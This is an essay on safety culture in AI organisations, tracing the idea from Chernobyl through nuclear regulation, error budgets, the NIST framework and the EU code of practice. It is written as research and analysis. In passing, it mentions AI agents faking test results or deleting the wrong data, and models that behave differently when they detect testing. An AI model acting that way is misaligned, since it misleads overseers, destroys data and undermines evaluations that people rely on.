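# Safety culture policies in AI organisations: writing them, measuring critical thinking, and avoiding governance theatre

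## What safety culture means and where the idea came from

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals, such as a production target or a launch date. The term comes from the nuclear industry. It spread over the following decades to other hazardous industries and to hospitals, and has now reached artificial intelligence. The US standards agency NIST, in a voluntary framework, and the European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, both ask developers to cultivate a similar culture. A company can respond by writing a policy without changing its habits. Critics call it governance theatre when a company's safety documents change none of its decisions.

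### Chernobyl and the definitions

On 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed one of its reactors. Four months later, Soviet experts presented their account of the accident in Vienna to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. In September, the agency's expert advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a summary report. The group used the phrase again in a 1988 statement of basic safety principles but left its meaning open, and plant operators had no guidance on how to assess their own safety culture.

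In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve, "as an overriding priority". The definition covers structure as well as attitude. Managers provide a framework of responsibilities, resources, training and audit, and staff at every level respond to it. The group wanted both because it thought good practices were inadequate if people carried them out mechanically. It expected every organisation to say that it already worked this way, so it added a long appendix of questions for self-examination and asked readers not to treat it as a yes/no checklist.

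A year later the group revised its account of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In 1986 it had given great weight to the Soviet version, which blamed the operators almost entirely. New evidence suggested that the reactor's design was also to blame. Lowering the control rods, the ordinary way to shut a reactor down, could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this flaw in 1983, but nobody corrected it. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the Soviet experts had cited a ban on continuous running below 700 megawatts that did not exist at the time. The group still thought the operators had acted with poor judgement, but it now found that designers and regulators had lacked a safety culture too. Soviet regulations had apparently contained many of the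 requirements of a good safety culture, but nobody had enforced them.

British health and safety specialists mostly use a 1993 definition by the UK's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. As Human Factors 101's *Safety culture* words it, safety culture arises from what individuals and groups value, believe and are able to do, and from their "patterns of behaviour". Together these determine how committed and proficient the organisation's safety management is. HSA's *Safety Culture*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, quotes nearly the same text. The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has since written its own definition. In the February 2025 edition of ONR's *Safety Culture*, it begins with assumptions so familiar that staff no longer state them, and ends with norms of behaviour that "consistently emphasise safety over competing goals".

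These definitions cause confusion because the 1993 wording implies that every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, while the IAEA's and ONR's wordings count only a good one. An organisation can therefore lack a safety culture altogether under the IAEA's and ONR's wordings, as the IAEA's advisers judged that Soviet nuclear plants did. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* mentions over 51 distinct definitions and repeats a complaint that the concept has "the definitional precision of a cloud". The neutral 1993 sense is more useful for studying AI companies because it leaves open whether a company's safety culture is good or bad.

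### Safety climate, risk culture and technical safety

Safety climate is what staff say, at one moment, about how seriously their organisation takes safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Why is organisational culture important?*, calls a climate survey a "snapshot" of the culture. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, argue for keeping the two terms separate because a questionnaire collects perceptions and generally cannot capture the rest of culture, such as behaviour and competence. In their survey of 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas, one respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from nobody in some areas to half the staff in others. A hospital or company may therefore have many different climates, which a single figure can hide.

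Risk culture is a broader term, common in banking, for how an organisation takes and handles all kinds of risk, including risks to its own money and reputation. Technical safety is the engineering that makes a product less likely to cause harm.

To illustrate all four ideas, suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Monday, and on Friday an engineer finds a test result that nobody can explain. The safety culture shows in whether her colleagues, without looking anything up, treat the result as a reason to wait or as a nuisance to deal with after launch. The safety climate shows in last month's survey, in which 85% of staff agreed that they could delay a release over a safety concern. The risk culture shows in how the executives weigh lost revenue, possible lawsuits and a rival's launch when deciding whether to delay. They may protect the company carefully while neglecting dangers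 to everyone else. Technical safety is the filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon. The company could have an excellent filter and still employ people who would hesitate to report that it had stopped working.

### Artefacts and controls

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein called the visible layer of a culture its "artefacts". Beneath them lie the values people profess and the assumptions they no longer notice. In safety governance the artefacts are mostly documents, such as policies, risk registers, audit reports, committee minutes and training records, whereas a control is an arrangement that changes what happens.

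Suppose the invented developer's release checklist includes the line "dangerous-capability tests complete". In one version of the company, a manager is meant to tick the line in a shared document, but the model goes out on Monday either way. In another, the deployment software will not publish the model until a named person outside the product team has signed, and the head of product cannot override that person. Both companies could use the same checklist. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to find a day when the line was left blank and check whether the release went ahead.

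At Chernobyl, the written test procedure prescribed a power level of 700 megawatts, but the operators could not reach it and began the test at 200. According to the IAEA's advisers, the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the test conditions on the spot while the reactor was highly unstable. The procedure was an artefact, because nothing prevented the test from starting at the wrong power. The changes that Soviet authorities reported after the accident included a two-key system for bypassing the reactor's emergency protection, which is a control. The procedure was still worth having, because it let investigators establish that the operators had departed from the plan.

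### High-reliability organisations

Much advice on building a safety culture draws on research into high-reliability organisations. HSE's *High reliability organisations* defines them as organisations that sustain almost error-free performance in hazardous conditions, where a mistake could be catastrophic. The research began as a response to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that sufficiently complex systems will have catastrophic accidents whatever their operators do. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents.

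Later writers condensed the findings into five traits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) sets them out for AI researchers. Such organisations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses closely and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They resist simple explanations, and employ people with varied training so that they hear competing explanations of an unusual event. A small group always knows in detail how the system is running. Teams practise handling surprises to get better at improvising. Authority depends on expertise, so any member of staff can raise an alarm and halt operations.

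The main reason to doubt these traits is that the researchers chose organisations they already considered nearly free of error and then described what they saw. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review for the Australian mining industry, the original Berkeley studies covered three American cases: the air traffic control system, an electricity company and the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. The researchers observed each at one point in time and did not study how it had become reliable. Without a comparison group of organisations that had accidents, nobody can tell which of the traits prevented accidents. All three organisations were also closely regulated and had little direct exposure to market pressure, so the traits may depend on conditions that a commercial company does not share.

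Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, goes further in *Issues in safety science*, arguing that it is impossible to identify high-reliability organisations on which to test or refine the theory.

There is little evidence from organisations that have tried to acquire these traits. The Sustainable Minerals Institute cites a search of nearly 1,500 papers that found much theory but very little on putting it into practice. It also describes a 2019 US Department of Veterans Affairs review of twenty articles on hospitals. Serious safety events fell significantly in hospitals that adopted the principles, but the reviewers rated the evidence for a causal link as low because the hospitals had made other changes in the same period. The traits are therefore best treated as reasonable hypotheses. This weakens Dietterich's recommendation that society deploy AI only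 in organisations that maintain high reliability. The usual sign of such an organisation is a long record without accidents, which a company releasing a new kind of system cannot have.

### Manheim's argument about AI

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, applied the idea to AI developers in a 2023 preprint. He argued that safety measures depend on people who care about safety. Audits, standards and risk analyses can help such people succeed, but most measures turn into box-ticking when people do not care, as when auditors examine a fraudulent company or carmakers cheat on emissions tests.

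The examples support Manheim's claim for measures that rely on the honesty of the people being inspected, but they support it less strongly for controls. A two-key system works even if the operator is indifferent to safety, provided that somebody else cared enough to install it and keeps it working. Manheim's claim is about most measures, so it allows for this exception, but controls still depend on whether the people with power over them care about safety.

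He then gave reasons to expect trouble in AI. People in the field disagree about what the risks are. Most of the harms are rare, lie in the future or fall on outsiders, so staff do not get the constant reminders that keep a pilot careful. Older industries build their cultures around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than future ones. AI companies took their norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed. Companies were neither hiring people who cared about safety culture nor putting safety ahead of profit, whereas he believed that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals stop everything when a safety problem appears.

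In December 2026 researchers still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and how soon. The disagreement may do less damage than Manheim feared, because people can agree on a rule even when their forecasts differ. The IAEA advisers thought it should be second nature for reactor staff never to run a reactor with almost all the shutdown rods withdrawn, and staff can form that habit without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Engineers at an AI company could likewise agree that a model must never act outside its permissions, even if they hold very different views about the risk of extinction.

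The point about exposure is now the most out of date. In 2023 most people used AI through a chat window, and its failures were usually bad answers given to people outside the companies that built it. Models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to files and software, and they write most of the code at the leading developers. An engineer whose agent fakes a test result or deletes the wrong data feels the consequences the same day. The gravest harms would still fall mainly on outsiders, though, and these smaller failures are useful as warnings only if someone follows them up. A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant exposed major weaknesses in the reactor design also used at Chernobyl, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused the accident.

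AI developers also now routinely test models for dangerous capabilities before release, bring in outsiders to attack the models, and monitor agents in use. This gives staff the regular safety work that Manheim thought AI lacked. He proposed red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and audits as partial substitutes for older drills. They are imperfect substitutes because a model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

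Changing a culture can take several years, according to HSE, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so the people and habits in place today will handle several generations of more capable systems. Manheim's complaint about hiring is harder to check from outside, because outsiders would learn little about what the other engineers care about by counting staff with "safety" in their job titles.

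His contrast with older industries on profit is too favourable to them. The IAEA advisers listed a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production among the causes of Chernobyl, and HSE still warns of a natural, unconscious bias among managers towards production over safety. The contrast is also too sweeping about AI, because developers have held back models on safety grounds after he wrote. But a company that holds back one model voluntarily can decide not to hold back the next if a rival has just launched. In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator can stop a company from going ahead. Governments gained comparable powers over AI models only recently and have used them little.

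## Whether a written policy can create a safety culture

A company that wants a safety culture usually begins by writing a policy, because a document is the part of the job it can finish by a deadline. Sceptics argue that a policy cannot prescribe a culture, because a culture consists of shared assumptions and habits, and a policy can prescribe only conduct and structure, such as who must sign a form or which committee reviews a release.

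The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. A board can order engineers to report every unexplained test result and discipline those who do not, but it cannot order them to find such a result worrying. However, the argument does not show that safety-culture policies are useless, as people often assume, without the further premise that a policy cannot influence what it cannot prescribe.

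### Culture as something to install

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argued against trying to engineer a safety culture. Some writers treated culture as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, which managers could measure and adjust. Others, including the researchers on high-reliability organisations, treated it as a product of good organisational design. Silbey rejected both views. Sociologists and anthropologists generally think that culture emerges from what people do and shapes what they do next. On this view, culture is the setting in which actions make sense, so nobody can reliably use it to produce a chosen result.

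She argues, in part, that staff have to treat most events as examples of something familiar to get through a day's work, but that this habit hides the early signs of an accident. By 2002, leaks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, but no engineer had considered that their deposits could eat into the vessel. A policy could have required staff to report leaks, but not to see a danger that nobody had imagined.

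Silbey's other main objection is about power. She observed that writers who promote safety culture hardly ever mention conflicting interests or inequality. They assume that managers and workers want the same thing, and they often concentrate on the attitudes of junior staff, who have the least authority. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also judged its safety by individual injury rates, and because these were improving, it was wrongly confident that it was controlling the hazards of the plant itself.

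Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) add that researchers lose analytic rigour when they narrow culture to "safety culture". In the BP case, for example, overtime was a staffing decision that a study of attitudes to safety could easily have left out.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn against treating culture like an operating system that an organisation can install. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in cold weather would be more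 dangerous. Managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch and went ahead despite the warnings.

This argument is hard to use against policies in general, because if Kroll and colleagues are right, even a company with an excellent culture would still need rules about what happens after somebody speaks up.

### Influence without prescription

Silbey's own theory also leaves room for policies to influence culture. If culture emerges from what people do, then a rule that changes what they do every day also influences the culture. She would reply that nobody can predict the result. That is a good reason to check what a policy has done, but it doesn't mean the policy has no influence.

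Her review even includes an example, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's comparison of NASA with the US air traffic control system. Air traffic staff routinely and openly discussed the most minor mishaps, while NASA's staff did not, and Vaughan concluded that this routine made the air traffic system better at detecting its own errors. An organisation can require such discussions in writing. But the comparison covers only two agencies, and they differ in other ways. Controllers handle aircraft all day and soon learn when something has gone wrong, whereas shuttle launches were rare.

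A policy can change daily conduct most directly by changing who may stop work. Silbey notes that junior staff often hold critical information but cannot persuade their superiors to believe it. An engineer with formal authority to halt a release can do so without persuading a superior first. A policy can also change what the company rewards, for instance by ending bonuses for meeting a launch date, and it can protect people who report problems. Protection makes speaking up less risky, although research on dissent suggests that formal permission is often not enough to get people to speak.

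Leaders can also use a policy to bind themselves. Kroll and colleagues argue that a concern prevents harm only if the organisation "has agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive". Otherwise, an engineer who raises a concern has to argue the case from scratch each time, usually under a deadline and against people who outrank her.

These changes can become part of the culture when people see how they work in practice. Suppose an engineer at an AI company uses her authority to stop a release, the launch slips by a week, and she is still promoted on schedule. Her colleagues learn that the company meant what it wrote. If her manager moves her to a less interesting project instead, they learn that it did not. The policy gave her the power to stop the release, but her colleagues' assumptions will come mostly from how her managers responded.

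### The US nuclear regulator's policy statement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has tried to influence culture in writing without prescribing it. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture by the emphasis on safety over competing goals, much as Britain's nuclear regulator now does, and lists nine traits of a positive safety culture.

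A company could write much of four of these traits into its procedures: finding and correcting problems promptly, planning and controlling work safely, seeking out chances to learn, and keeping an environment in which people can raise concerns without retaliation. The other five, which depend more on character and habit, are leaders' commitment to safety in what they decide and do, personal responsibility from everyone, communication that stays focused on safety, mutual trust and respect, and a questioning attitude. A questioning attitude is the nuclear industry's term for the habit of looking for hidden hazards and doubting assumptions. A workshop of regulators, companies and members of the public had agreed on the other eight traits in February 2010. The NRC's staff added this one because they wanted the list to address complacency, and because an industry study had found strong support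 for it among plant workers.

The commission preferred a policy statement to a binding rule because it thought a statement would engage the industry more effectively. The statement had to suit hospitals and industrial radiographers as well as power stations, and neither the NRC nor the states that share its work can enforce it. The commission also distinguished between an organisation's performance and its values, much as sceptics do. It said that regulators could monitor performance and use it to judge compliance, but that the NRC "will not monitor or trend values", which were each organisation's responsibility. It added that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections.

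In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) wrote mockingly that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had put on record that positive safety cultures were "swell" but had done nothing to require them.

He was right about the statement, but NRC inspectors do record cultural weaknesses by another route. When they find a failing at a reactor, they consider what kind of behaviour contributed to it. Until this year they could choose from 23 labels, known as cross-cutting aspects: fourteen for human performance, six for how the plant finds and fixes problems, and three for whether staff feel free to raise concerns. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), a staff paper, six findings with the same label within twelve months make a "theme". If the theme persists through three consecutive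 assessment periods, the NRC considers whether the plant has a "cross-cutting issue". Inspectors therefore record the behaviour behind breaches of ordinary safety requirements, rather than breaches of the policy statement itself.

The NRC was already labelling findings in this way before 2011, so the statement did not create the practice. NRC staff have also not fully followed the commission's remark about inspections. Under an NRC (2021) inspection procedure, regional administrators use an appendix of safety-culture traits to decide what a follow-up team should examine, for example after allegations about a plant's culture. The guidance for independent assessments by the NRC describes traits as the visible aspects of a safety culture.

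Some evidence suggests that the labels help predict a plant's later performance. The staff paper cites an earlier review in which plants that had reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as other plants to drop out of the NRC's best performance category within a year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an event that the NRC classes as a possible precursor to an accident. But a plant needs several findings to reach that threshold, and a plant with many findings might decline regardless of how the findings are labelled. The comparison alone does not show that the cultural labels add any predictive value to a count of findings.

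It is harder to show that the programme has improved anyone's culture. In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six. Over the next decade, plants crossed a threshold 18 times, counting single labels and the three broad areas. The NRC identified only two cross-cutting issues in that time. Under the old threshold it would have recorded 89 themes, half of which lasted one assessment period. NRC staff concluded that plants were correcting themselves without further intervention, while some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high for the programme to work. The numbers fit both explanations. In a 2023 review, the NRC found that the programme had not fully met its objectives.

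The staff considered abolishing the programme but recommended keeping a simpler version, because no other part of routine reactor oversight tracked safety culture. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in January, the commissioners agreed to replace the 23 labels with the three broad areas and asked staff to reconsider the thresholds. Inspectors appear to have made the change, as the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an August inspection report, invites the operator to dispute a "cross-cutting area assignment". Inspectors should now spend less time arguing over which label fits, but a manager will learn less from "human performance" than from one of the 14 narrower labels it replaced.

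The commissioners also decided that several findings of low to moderate significance would no longer add up to a rating of degraded performance. That rating brings an inspection in which the NRC judges independently whether cultural weaknesses contributed to a plant's problems. No plant had received it through such findings alone since 2015, so the immediate loss may be small. In March the commission voted for wider changes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that these, together with earlier and proposed changes, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justified the cut partly by citing the industry's better performance since 2000. That improvement is not evidence that the 2011 statement worked unless someone separates the statement's effect from everything else that changed. With fewer inspections, companies also have less outside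 pressure to live up to the statement.

### Error budgets

Technology companies have a more mechanical way of enforcing a priority. Many use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service is allowed in a given period.

Suppose a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time each month. The service may then be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes. A faulty update on the 6th takes it down for 30 minutes, and another update on the 15th takes it down for 20, so the team has exceeded the limit by 6.8 minutes. Under a typical rule, it must stop launching new features and work on reliability until the service is back within the limit, which in this example means the start of the next month. With a target of 99.99%, the monthly limit would be only 4.32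 minutes, and the first outage would have been almost seven times that long.

The rule doesn't prescribe an attitude, but it gives developers a new reason to care about reliability. An outage would otherwise be mainly a problem for the engineers who keep the service running. Because the rule makes it stop the developers' own launches too, they have more reason to test an update before releasing it. As this happens repeatedly, people may come to see delays as normal. Kroll and colleagues describe the discipline as a combination of thresholds and a culture in which delaying a launch is acceptable despite the cost.

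Kroll and colleagues disagree with the standard textbook on the subject, which says that the error budget "removes the politics" from negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers. They argue that the budget formalises the politics and moves it to the point when the target is set. The two sides still argue about speed and reliability, but they do so before anybody knows which launch the target will delay. Leaders often keep the power to override a halt, but reliability engineering deliberately makes overrides burdensome and requires a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, after each one. Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work largely because reliability engineers campaigned for leaders to commit in advance to the long-term value of a reputation for reliability.

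They offer error budgets as a precedent, but this is not a controlled test. Large online platforms are very reliable, but the companies that adopt error budgets may already have cared about reliability. The case does show how a written threshold can change what people want to do, which the sceptical argument leaves out.

The method only partly applies to the dangers of advanced AI. A company can measure downtime to the second, has enough outages to learn from, and loses money when they happen. It cannot measure a model's capacity to help someone build a weapon with comparable precision, and no number of catastrophes is acceptable. Kroll and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability engineers, who accept "the right amount" of failure, from safety engineers, who try to avoid certain losses altogether. An AI developer could still use the same kind of rule for things it can count. For example,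 it could stop releases whenever the backlog of uninvestigated alerts from its monitoring systems passes an agreed number, and require a written explanation from any executive who allows a release anyway.

### When the sceptical argument holds

The sceptics are right that a policy gives staff no reason to behave differently if it only describes good values and changes nobody's powers, rewards, protection or prior commitments. The company may then end up with what sociologists call symbolic compliance.

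They are also right when leaders can set a commitment aside with few consequences. In the 1960s the US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE to assure the quality of work on submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues point to the USS Scorpion, a submarine lost in 1968. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster during the Cold War. Investigators never established why it sank, so the missing work may not have been the cause, but the case shows that even a strict organisation relaxed its own requirements when it was in a hurry.

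Policies are weakest against dangers that nobody has foreseen. A company can give people time and authority to investigate oddities, which might have helped at Davis-Besse, but it cannot specify in advance what they ought to notice. A policy that requires strict obedience may make matters worse. Silbey cites research showing that organisations often recover from near disasters because workers depart from procedure and improvise. Pilots train to judge when to follow a protocol and when to break it. A safety policy for engineers should leave similar room for judgement, at least on the side of caution, by always letting them stop for a reason the policy does not list.

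The hardest cases arise when safety conflicts with the company's interests. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company can bind itself when it has a long-term interest in doing so, as it does to prevent outages and data loss. If safety conflicts with both its short-term and its long-term interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example from a regulator. Silbey's history supports this. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, insurers had to pay for accidents, so they had a reason to prevent them. They formed the first fire departments and set up a laboratory to test electrical equipment. Together with regulators, courts and trade unions, they made up what she calls countervailing power.

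An AI developer faces both kinds of case. It has good reason to follow an internal rule about outages, because its customers will leave if its service keeps failing. The gravest risks from its models, however, fall mainly on outsiders, while the company bears the cost of delaying a release. Fear of lawsuits, regulation and disgrace gives its leaders some long-term interest in restraint, but not always enough. They can write a policy that lets an engineer stop a release, but unless somebody outside the company can hold them to it, they can change it when she tries to use that power.

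## What current standards and laws ask AI developers to do

Five texts now call for AI developers to have a safety culture, or protections that would support one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, are voluntary. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers that sign it use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes. A company can meet many of the provisions with documents alone, but a few depend on how staff feel or on what the company does after someone objects.

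### GOVERN 4.1 in the NIST framework

The phrase "critical thinking and safety-first mindset" comes from the framework that NIST released on 26 January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), one aim of the govern function is that teams "are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". That aim has three outcomes. Under GOVERN 4.1, an organisation has policies and practices to foster the mindset wherever it designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Under GOVERN 4.2, teams document the risks of their technology and communicate its impacts. Under GOVERN 4.3, the organisation has practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information.

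An organisation meets GOVERN 4.1 by having policies and practices intended to foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". A company could therefore report that its policies were in place even if they had changed nobody's thinking. The word "practices" implies more than written documents, but NIST lets the organisation decide what counts as a practice.

The framework has an online companion, the Playbook, which suggests ways to reach each outcome. For GOVERN 4.1, NIST's *Govern* lists five actions:

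1. Involve legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of a system's design.
2. Promote effective challenge, meaning critical review by people able to change a decision, in order to reduce groupthink.
3. Give people incentives for safety-first thinking and critical review.
4. Protect insiders who report serious problems with AI systems.
5. Build the prevention of harm into every stage of a system's life.

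NIST names three possible mechanisms for effective challenge. One is the "three lines of defense", in which separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing. The others are audits of models and red-teaming by people independent of the developers. NIST accepts that three separate teams may be impractical for a small organisation, whose leaders can build a risk culture by other means.

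These suggestions are sensible and concern things that a policy can influence. But four of the five begin with "Establish policies", and most companies would also carry out the other, on whistleblowers, by writing a policy. The advice on incentives leaves open whether a company should change its bonuses, promotions or only the praise it gives at staff meetings. NIST does not suggest how a company could tell whether critical thinking had increased.

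NIST also offers five questions that an organisation can answer in writing. Three are about whether the organisation has documentation of the system's development and testing, manuals for responding to incidents, and written procedures for operators to report incidents and near misses. The fourth is whether staff widely follow information-sharing practices that help them avoid repeating failed designs. The fifth is how users might benefit from learning that a system performs differently from its developer's claims. None covers whether a reviewer's objection has ever changed a design or delayed a launch, although effective challenge is one of NIST's suggested actions.

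Suppose a company has a near-miss reporting form that every employee can find, but nobody has filled it in for two years. The company can truthfully answer that its reporting process is documented and available. Asking how many reports staff had filed, and what the company changed as a result, would have exposed the problem.

NIST would object to anyone using the framework this way. The Core states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and other parts of it bear more directly on decisions. For example, regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and a system ready for deployment should carry no more remaining risk than the organisation has decided to tolerate. A company that applied the whole framework conscientiously would have to make such decisions, but NIST lets organisations choose among the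 categories, and a company in a hurry may prefer those it can complete by writing a document.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note added to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) after publication. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure. The agency will update the Playbook only after it finishes revising the framework.

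The White House's instruction affects GOVERN 3, whose title refers to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", but not the wording of GOVERN 4.1. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, and diversity includes discipline, experience and expertise as well as demographics. NIST reasons that a diverse team shares ideas and assumptions more openly, which helps it find problems. Researchers on high-reliability organisations recommended varied training for much the same reason. NIST could keep the part about disciplines and expertise. If it deletes all of GOVERN 3.1, the framework will contain less guidance on how a team comes to question its own assumptions.

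### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), applies to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Systemic risk includes large-scale dangers such as loss of human control over a model.

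Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The drafters then give seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
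2. The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and allows people to challenge them.
3. Staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
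6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate in any form against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Measure 8.3 joins the last two indicators in its list with "and/or", so a signatory does not have to show all seven. Because the indicators are described as examples, it could also offer evidence of its own. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities for systemic risk, is stricter. Under that measure, a company is presumed to have complied if it does "all of the following", including assigning oversight to a board committee or a similar body. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption, which gives a company flexibility but means it cannot be sure in advance that any particular combination of indicators will be enough.

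A company that relied on the sixth indicator alone, by sending its staff an annual email about whistleblowing, would probably not satisfy the code. This is because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the code's purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the glossary defines "appropriate" measures as ones suitable and necessary for that purpose. A company that ran no staff survey would have a better case if it could show that people used its reporting channels and that their reports had led to changes.

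The survey indicator is unusual because a company meets it only if the answers show that staff are comfortable. But the drafters set no minimum score and do not ask for results by team. An average can hide large differences between teams, as it did in the hospitals that Sexton and colleagues surveyed. An AI company could report a good score even if the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities is afraid to object.

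The indicator on reporting channels also concerns what happens in practice, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. A company with few reports may have few problems, or staff who expect trouble if they complain. The second half of the indicator helps because an inspector can trace ten past reports to see who investigated each one, how long that took and whether anything changed.

The promise not to retaliate covers anyone who acquired the information through work for the company, which would include contractors, and counts negative evaluations and a hostile working environment as retaliation. But it mentions information given to "competent authorities", and the grammar leaves unclear whether it also covers someone who publishes their concerns. It does not expressly protect an engineer who tells only her manager, which is how most concerns are likely to begin. The indicators on challenge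 and on comfort in raising concerns partly fill this gap.

European workers also have rights that do not depend on the code. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires companies with at least 50 workers to run internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so it protects an engineer in Dublin more than one in San Francisco.

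Other parts of the chapter may do more for safety culture than Measure 8.3, although they do not use the word "culture". Under Measure 8.1, a company is presumed to have complied only if, among other conditions, the executive who monitors systemic risk is not responsible for research or product development that could create it. Measure 8.2 covers the staff, money, information and computing power that people need to carry out their responsibilities. After putting a model on the market, a signatory must review its safety framework at least once a year and list any times it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep a record of its key decisions on systemic risk and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. An inspector could use these records to check whether objections had ever changed a decision.

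Under the code, developers are also supposed to go ahead with a release only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so lenient criteria would make this condition easier to meet.

### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has also accepted Measure 8.3. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

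Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing those measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta could therefore have to explain what it does instead of Measure 8.3. For companies that have signed, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then face the same questions as companies that never signed.

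Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after what artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls a grace period. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed some other parts of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 and August 2028.

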